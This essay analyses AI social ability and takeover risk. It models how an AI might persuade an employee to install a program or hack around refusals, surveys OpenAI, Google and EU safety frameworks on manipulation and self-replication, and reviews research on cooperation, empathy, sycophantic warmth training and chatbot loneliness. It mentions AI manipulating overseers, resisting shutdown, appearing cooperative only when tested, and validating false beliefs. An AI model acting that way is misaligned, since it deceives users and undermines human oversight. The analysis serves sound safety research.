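Multiplying the success rates for each stage assumes, among other things, that the stages are independent, so that success at one doesn't make success at another more or less likely. Suppose half of all companies are careless and half are careful, and an AI gets past each of two defences 90% of the time at careless companies and 10% at careful ones. Its overall success rate against each defence is 50%, and multiplying the two rates gives a 25% chance of passing both. The true figure is 41%, because both defences are weak at the careless companies.

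The calculation also assumes that no other ability can replace the weak one. The table shows the chance that the whole plan works if the AI can install the program by hacking when persuasion fails, and the two methods succeed independently.

| Chance that hacking could replace persuasion | Persuasion works 10% of the time | Persuasion works 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7% | 36% |
| 50% | 40% | 54% |
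| 90% | 66% | 68% |

Better social skill adds almost nothing to an AI's power if the AI can get the same results by hacking. Social skill matters much more when defenders prevent this, for example by requiring an employee to approve every installation in person.

Extra attempts can also make up for a weak ability. If the AI could approach ten employees, each with an independent 10% chance of agreeing, at least one would agree 65% of the time, and the whole plan would work 47% of the time. But if one refusal in five leads to a report that ends the attack, even unlimited approaches would succeed only 36% of the time, and the whole plan 26%. More copies are therefore less useful against alert opponents than in mathematics, where a failed attempt at a proof doesn't make the next one harder.

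Even if each of an AI's possible plans is unlikely to work, the chance that at least one works can be substantial. Five independent plans with a 7% chance each would give about a 30% chance that at least one worked. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, warns against concentrating on one detailed story, because several different paths could each end in catastrophe. He also distinguishes the few capabilities that are crucial to such a path from superintelligence in general. If all five plans required the same ability and the AI lacked it, they would tend to fail together.

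### How safety rules treat social ability

AI developers publish frameworks listing which capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. OpenAI's first version tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Cybersecurity and AI self-improvement closely match Bostrom's hacking and intelligence amplification, but the framework no longer tracks persuasion.

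OpenAI now tracks a capability only if it could cause severe harm, which the company defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The threat must also be plausible, measurable, impossible without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said persuasion didn't meet these criteria, but didn't say which ones it failed. It also said that many of the risks from persuasion need solutions from society as a whole. It relies instead on measures such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the change.

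Persuasion probably fits the last criterion worst. Opinions usually change over weeks or months, which gives opponents time to reply. Persuasion is easy to measure, but nobody knows how to convert a 13-point change in opinion into deaths or dollars.

Social skill still has a small place in the framework. OpenAI lists "long-range autonomy" as a research category, meaning a risk it studies but has not set High and Critical thresholds for. This category covers a model that could carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction, including any social engineering (tricking people into giving access) the attack required. OpenAI treats social skill here as one stage of a larger attack, as in the example of the employee who installs a program.

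Google made the opposite choice in September 2025, when it announced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A critical capability level is the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protections. The new level builds on Google DeepMind's research into how AI manipulates people.

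Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". These changes must also be likely to cause severe additional harm compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory and doesn't quantify severe harm or say how large a change in beliefs counts as substantial.

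Google DeepMind (2026) has begun to measure AI manipulation in experiments with human participants. Some people use a model that researchers have explicitly told to steer them, some use one without that explicit instruction, and others use no AI. The researchers measure changes in participants' attitudes and behaviour. The tests cover both capability (how well manipulation works) and propensity (how readily the model attempts it).

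Before general release, a model that reaches the threshold needs a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that its risks are acceptable. Google also recommends a moderate level of security against theft of the model. It doesn't recommend stronger security because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework for similar reasons. The companies seem to disagree more about whether this kind of framework should cover slow dangers than about how dangerous manipulation is.

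The final 2025 version of the European Union's code of practice, which developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, lists harmful manipulation as one of four main risks, alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. METR's sample safety framework, based on the code's third draft, lists the same four.

OpenAI therefore has to consider manipulation under the code even though it dropped persuasion from its own list. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets European and Californian rules. The framework describes the risk as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", and its examples include election interference and other campaigns that could undermine democratic processes. This idea of harm differs from the one in the Preparedness Framework, because an AI could distort an election without killing anyone or destroying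 property.

The governance framework sets three tiers of capability for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI says its approach is still exploratory and that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. Monitoring is reasonable for influence operations, which involve many accounts and messages, but it would help less if a model persuaded one important official in a single conversation.

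| Document | Version in late 2026 | Treatment of social ability | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | April 2025, under revision | Persuasion excluded; social engineering studied as part of autonomy | None |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Harmful manipulation is a systemic risk | None yet |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, April 2026 | Harmful manipulation is a misuse risk | One exploratory level |
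| EU code of practice | 2025 | Harmful manipulation is a systemic risk | Developers set their own |

Constantin reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework when it rated a model Critical for cybersecurity for the first time. OpenAI apparently hadn't published a replacement by early December.

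These rules on manipulation mainly concern people who misuse a model to influence others. Bostrom also worried about an AI manipulating its own overseers. Other parts of the company frameworks cover some of this danger. OpenAI studies whether models could undermine their safeguards, including by deception, and Google has a lower warning level for models stealthy enough to get around basic oversight. But neither company sets a threshold for how well a model can persuade its overseers.

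### Speed, copies and creativity in the rules

None of these documents sets a threshold for how fast a model thinks, how many copies of it run at once or how creative it is, but the companies track some of the effects of these abilities.

For speed, both companies watch the pace of AI research. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement if it can do superhuman AI research, or if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. Google has a threshold for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond its historical rate. A very fast model that made no difference to research would not reach either threshold.

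OpenAI's research categories include "autonomous replication and adaptation", a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. This covers copies a model makes of itself, not the thousands a company may choose to run. Google considers the scale of a release when it judges the remaining risk, but sets no limit on the number of copies.

Creativity counts toward OpenAI's Critical levels mainly when it produces something dangerous. A model can reach the Critical level in biology by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, and in cybersecurity by inventing and carrying out new strategies of attack. A model that invented equally original strategies for winning elections would not reach the Critical level in either field.

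Google's highest research threshold comes closest to accounting for the number of copies of a model. A model reaches it by fully automating the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a cost comparable to the team's. If the computing cost of a fixed task keeps falling fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model that only just met the cost condition could do the work of four such teams for the same price a year later, but its rating would stay the same.

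## Whether social and emotional skill makes an AI safer

Company safety frameworks treat social skill mainly as a way to manipulate people. But an AI that couldn't take people into account might also be dangerous, since it could harm them without intending to. Whether more social skill would make an AI safer depends on whether understanding people leads it to cooperate with or care about them.

### Training for a world that doesn't react

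In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI systems reserve restaurant tables, and each learns to make phantom bookings so that its own users get seats. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking, while pricing software treats the phantom bookings as real demand. Fully booked restaurants end up half empty, prices surge, and hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though every system has done what its designers asked.

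A solipsist believes that only their own mind exists. Trivedi and colleagues call an approach to AI solipsistic if its designers assume that the world won't react to the system, that the future will resemble the training data, and that other people and programs are just part of the environment.

These assumptions are built into the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent making a series of choices. It has five parts:

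- S, the possible situations, such as which tables are free
- A, the actions available to the agent
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in situation s
- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count

The agent looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises its expected total reward J(π). P and R stay the same whatever policy it adopts. This assumption suits a maze, but not a city where restaurant managers notice phantom bookings and change their behaviour in response.

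A Markov game has several agents, each with its own actions and rewards, and the next situation depends on what all of them do. The best policy for one agent therefore depends on the policies of the others, so designers look for an equilibrium instead of a single best policy. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent would gain by changing only its own.

Trivedi and colleagues call the resulting loss of performance the train-test-deploy gap:

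Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

J_train is the agent's expected reward if the world keeps behaving as it did in the historical data, and J_deploy is its expected reward once others have reacted.

Suppose a diner has a 50% chance of getting a table, and in past data each phantom booking raised that chance by 10 percentage points. With x phantom bookings, the predicted chance is (50 + 10x)%. Once restaurants react by overbooking, the true chance is 2x² points lower than predicted, so the gap grows with each additional booking.

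| Phantom bookings per diner | Success predicted from past data | Success after restaurants react |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 58% |
| 2 | 70% | 62% |
| 3 | 80% | 62% |
| 4 | 90% | 58% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% |

Beyond three bookings, each further improvement on past data makes the real result worse. Trivedi and colleagues call this "self-undermining" and prove that it occurs if other agents react strongly enough and their reactions hurt the system. The second condition holds for phantom bookings but not for every product. For example, if diners learn to describe what they want more clearly, they help the booking system.

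An obvious remedy is to train the AI to predict these reactions. Trivedi and colleagues object that a powerful new system creates situations with no precedent in the data, that people change their behaviour once they know something is predicting it, and that there are too many combinations of reactions to model. These are good reasons to doubt that prediction could be perfect, but weaker reasons to think it couldn't be good enough, since companies already launch products successfully in markets full of competitors.

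They also argue that even perfect prediction would not be enough. In an open society, people accept important decisions partly because they can challenge them. An AI that correctly foresaw everyone's reactions and imposed the best outcome would deny people that chance, so they might resist even a good decision.

### Cooperation as a property of the whole system

Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones. This can include competition that leads to a good arrangement. Their central claim is that cooperation in this sense is not one more skill for developers to improve.

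Suppose two booking companies each choose between making honest bookings and cheating with phantom ones. Each earns 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns 2 and the honest company earns nothing. Both being honest and both cheating are equilibria, because a company that changed alone would earn less, falling from 3 to 2 in the first case and from 1 to 0 in the second. Yet each company earns three times as much when both are honest as when both cheat.

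A company that thinks its rival will be honest with probability q expects 3q from honesty and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, from cheating. Honesty is the better choice only if q is above one half. A company that understands a dishonest rival perfectly will therefore cheat too. Better understanding will not get the two companies out of this bad equilibrium, but a rule could. If restaurants charged a deposit that cost each cheating company 2, cheating would earn 0 against an honest rival and −1 against a cheating one, so honesty would always be the better choice.

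Trivedi and colleagues' argument gives only limited support to the idea that social skill makes AI safe. It better supports changing the conditions in which AI operates. They recommend testing systems against people and programs that adapt, designing rules that make cooperation worthwhile, and making sure people keep the skills they need to supervise AI. Radiologists who always work with an AI, for example, may become worse at noticing the errors it misses.

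Developers might reply that they already train models to be helpful, to ask about unclear requests and to defer to people. Trivedi and colleagues respond that this training uses a fixed body of human feedback, but real users and rival systems learn to exploit the model's habits. A capable model might also learn to appear cooperative only during tests.

But even if cooperation is a property of the whole system, it can be much easier to achieve when the individual agents are trustworthy. A company known for keeping its promises raises its rival's estimate of q, which can move both companies to the better equilibrium.

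Genewein and colleagues make a different objection. The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence covers all computable tasks, including every cooperative one and many in which the environment keeps changing, so in principle a system that maximised its score would not be solipsistic. They concede in a footnote that in practice developers mostly measure scores on large numbers of static tasks, and that building a highly cooperative superintelligence will probably require much more careful training and testing. Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind co-wrote both papers, and the two groups seem to agree on the practical problem.

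Another weakness of the theoretical reply is that the set of all tasks includes some in which betraying a partner earns the highest reward. A system that maximised its score would betray its partner in those tasks. The measure therefore rewards the ability to cooperate when cooperation raises the score, rather than a tendency to cooperate.

### Empathy as part of intelligence

The British philosopher David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom in 1998, thinks a complete intelligence would care about others. He argues that IQ tests measure a narrow part of intelligence and leave out perspective-taking and empathy. His "full-spectrum superintelligence" would understand other beings' experiences as well as its own.

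Pearce's example is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else being touched. A mind with a far stronger version of this ability would experience another's pain much as it experiences its own, and would have a similar reason to prevent that pain. On this view, indifference to suffering is partly a failure to understand it.

Pearce is right that "intelligence" often means something too narrow, but a wider definition doesn't remove the danger. A system that was superhuman at planning, hacking and persuasion but lacked empathy could still seize power, even though it wouldn't count as a full-spectrum superintelligence. Pearce also thinks that digital computers can't have unified conscious experiences, so they could never have the kind of understanding he describes. Even if he is right about full-spectrum superintelligence,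 his argument is no reason to expect kindness from the AI that companies are building.

Other researchers have proposed giving machines something like affective empathy. In *Preventing antisocial robots*, a 2023 article in *Science Robotics*, Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues warned that artificial empathy limited to recognising feelings and displaying sympathy could produce machines that behave like sociopaths. They proposed making artificial agents vulnerable by giving each one something like a body to maintain, so that harm mattered to it. The agent would use the same machinery to represent harm to others.

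An agent with a strong interest in its own survival may resist being switched off. People also often feel more empathy for one child in a photograph than for thousands they can't see, and a machine that closely copied human empathy might copy this bias.

A more modest approach doesn't require the machine to feel anything. Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at the company AE Studio trained language models to have similar internal activity when processing text about themselves and comparable text about others. In one test, where a burglar asks which room contains the more valuable object, the training reduced one small model's deceptive answers from about 74% to 17%. This is encouraging evidence of honesty but weak evidence of concern for others, because many kind people would lie to a burglar.

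### Understanding people without caring about them

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence's only final goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible. It could detect exactly how frightened people were of it, and this information would help it predict their resistance without giving it any reason to stop.

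The argument is easier to follow if we separate an agent's predictions from its goals. An agent that plans can choose the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(r | a) × U(r)

The sum is over the ways r another person might respond. P(r | a) is the probability of each response, and U(r) is how much the agent wants it. Cognitive empathy makes the agent's estimates of P more accurate, but it doesn't change U.

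Suppose a bank customer is 60% likely to reveal a password if a caller says that thieves are emptying the account, and 5% likely if the caller simply asks for it. A fraudster who knows this will make the frightening call, and a bank employee who knows it will warn the customer about such calls. Deceiving people and reassuring them require much the same knowledge of what they already believe, what they will find plausible and what they are likely to check.

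The thesis is only about what is possible, so it leaves open whether a particular training method would produce understanding and concern together. Language models might develop both, since they learn from human writing, in which people who understand others often help them. But that writing also includes many successful liars. The thesis is therefore a good reason not to treat social understanding as proof of good intentions, but it is not a reason to assume bad ones.

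### Which social skills favour joint gains

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Allan Dafoe and colleagues called for research on the abilities that help people and machines find and achieve joint gains. They grouped these abilities under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and acknowledged that progress in these areas could also make AI better at deception and coercion.

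They reply that improving social skill across the board could help cooperation more than exploitation. If both sides of a dispute become better at outwitting each other, much of the gain cancels out, as when two rivals hire equally good lawyers. But both can benefit if they become better at finding an agreement they prefer.

The gains cancel out only if both sides improve. If an AI became much better at reading people while people became no better at reading it, the AI would gain an advantage that nothing offset. Dafoe and colleagues' reply is therefore more reassuring if everyone has a capable AI adviser than if one powerful system deals with unaided people.

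The effect also depends on which skill improves. The ability to make a promise that others can verify usually favours joint gains. In the booking example, a company that could prove it would be honest would raise its rival's q to 1, and both could earn 3. Designing fair rules, such as a deposit for each reservation, also helps. Skill at false reassurance favours exploitation. Understanding what others want can lead to either outcome, because a negotiator can use it to find a better deal for everyone or to discover how much the other side can be made to pay.

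Even the ability to make binding promises can be used for harm, because a threat is a kind of promise. A blackmailer who can prove they will carry out a threat is more dangerous than one who may be bluffing. A useful test of a social skill is whether the other party would want the AI to have it. Most customers would want a company to be able to prove its honesty, but few would want it to know when they are too tired to argue.

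When some parties gain by cooperating, others can also lose. Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments in which AI pricing agents settled on prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. The sellers' agents cooperated well with each other, and buyers paid more as a result.

### What warmth training does

Some developers train models to sound warm and friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what else this training changes. They rewrote answers from real conversations with language models in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They then trained five models, ranging from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers.

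The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models gave wrong answers 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, with the largest increase, 8.6 points, on medical questions. The increases in the paper's abstract are larger, at 10 to 30 points.

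The harm was greater when users seemed vulnerable. If a message expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model gently disagrees, while the warm model sympathises and says the user is right.

Because the researchers changed the training themselves, this is much better evidence of cause than a comparison of existing warm and cold chatbots. They also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so additional training alone doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors. A general loss of ability doesn't explain them either, because the warm models did about as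 well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on the knowledge test. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reported the same average increase but tried cold training on only two models. Cold models made significantly fewer errors than warm ones in about 90% of comparisons in that version and 79% in the final one. The final title is also more cautious, replacing "makes" with "can reduce".

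The results don't show that every kind of warmth makes a model less accurate. The experiment's definition of a warm style included validating language, so it isn't surprising that the models learned to validate false beliefs. A different training set could reward answers that acknowledge the user's sadness and then explain that the Earth is round. The experiment does show that a friendly manner is a poor sign of concern for the user, since a friend who cared about someone would tell them they were taking the wrong medicine.

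### Chatbots and loneliness

A model's emotional style might also affect how people relate to one another. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

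People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the four weeks, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely they had been at the start. They also socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. The researchers didn't assign the amount of time, so long conversations might have made people lonelier, or people who were getting lonelier might have talked for longer. Average loneliness fell slightly, but the study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT was responsible. They note that holidays or the change of season could also explain the drop.

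The random comparisons are better evidence of what the design did. For a given amount of daily use, people assigned to either voice were slightly less lonely than those assigned to text. The estimated benefit was no larger for the engaging voice than for the neutral one, so emotional expressiveness probably wasn't the reason. However, adjusting for daily use can distort the result, because the voice itself may have changed how long people talked. Those with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those with text.

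In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead randomly assigned how long people went without AI. They asked 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, and used software to block more than 30 assistants. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, roughly the difference between the 50th and 46th percentiles of loneliness. They also spent time with more people in person. Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered again.

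This is evidence that ordinary AI use can cause a little loneliness, but it doesn't show that emotional design is the cause. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some people in the two-week group said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. A useful AI with no social skill could reduce human contact in this way.

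The trial also gives a reason for caution about the link between heavy use and loneliness in the OpenAI and MIT study. People who used AI for longer each day didn't benefit more from giving it up, although people with older accounts did. But participants knew how long they had gone without AI, which may have influenced their answers. They had also all been willing to stop using it for $40 a week, an offer that people who depend on a chatbot for company might refuse.

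*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In the survey, 33% had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend were lonelier. Gallup warns that the survey can't show whether AI companionship affects people's social lives, whether lonely people turn to AI, or whether something else explains the link. For example, a teenager who has just moved to a new town might be lonely and talk to a chatbot for the same reason. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, so most of those who had used AI as a companion also had a human friend.

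### Social capability and prosocial propensity

Much of this dispute comes from using "social skill" to mean both the ability to understand and influence people and the tendency to use one's abilities for other people's benefit. Pearce thinks that enough of this ability leads to the tendency, while Bostrom thinks that a system could have any amount of one without the other.

Better social and emotional skill helps people if the AI system already has good aims. An assistant that wants to help but takes "I'm fine" literally may leave someone alone in a crisis, and better understanding would prevent this mistake. The same improvement would make a system with bad aims more dangerous, because it could tell which people were too upset to question its advice. Whether social skill makes an AI safer therefore depends on what the system tends to do with it, which tests of emotional understanding don't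 measure.

A warm manner is not evidence that a model tends to do people good, because pleasing people can conflict with helping them. Tests can measure understanding, manner and concern separately. For example, researchers could ask a model what a sad user wrongly believes about a medicine, then see whether it corrects the user in conversation. If it can identify the mistake but still agrees with the user, it needs training that rewards telling people the truth rather than more practice at understanding them.
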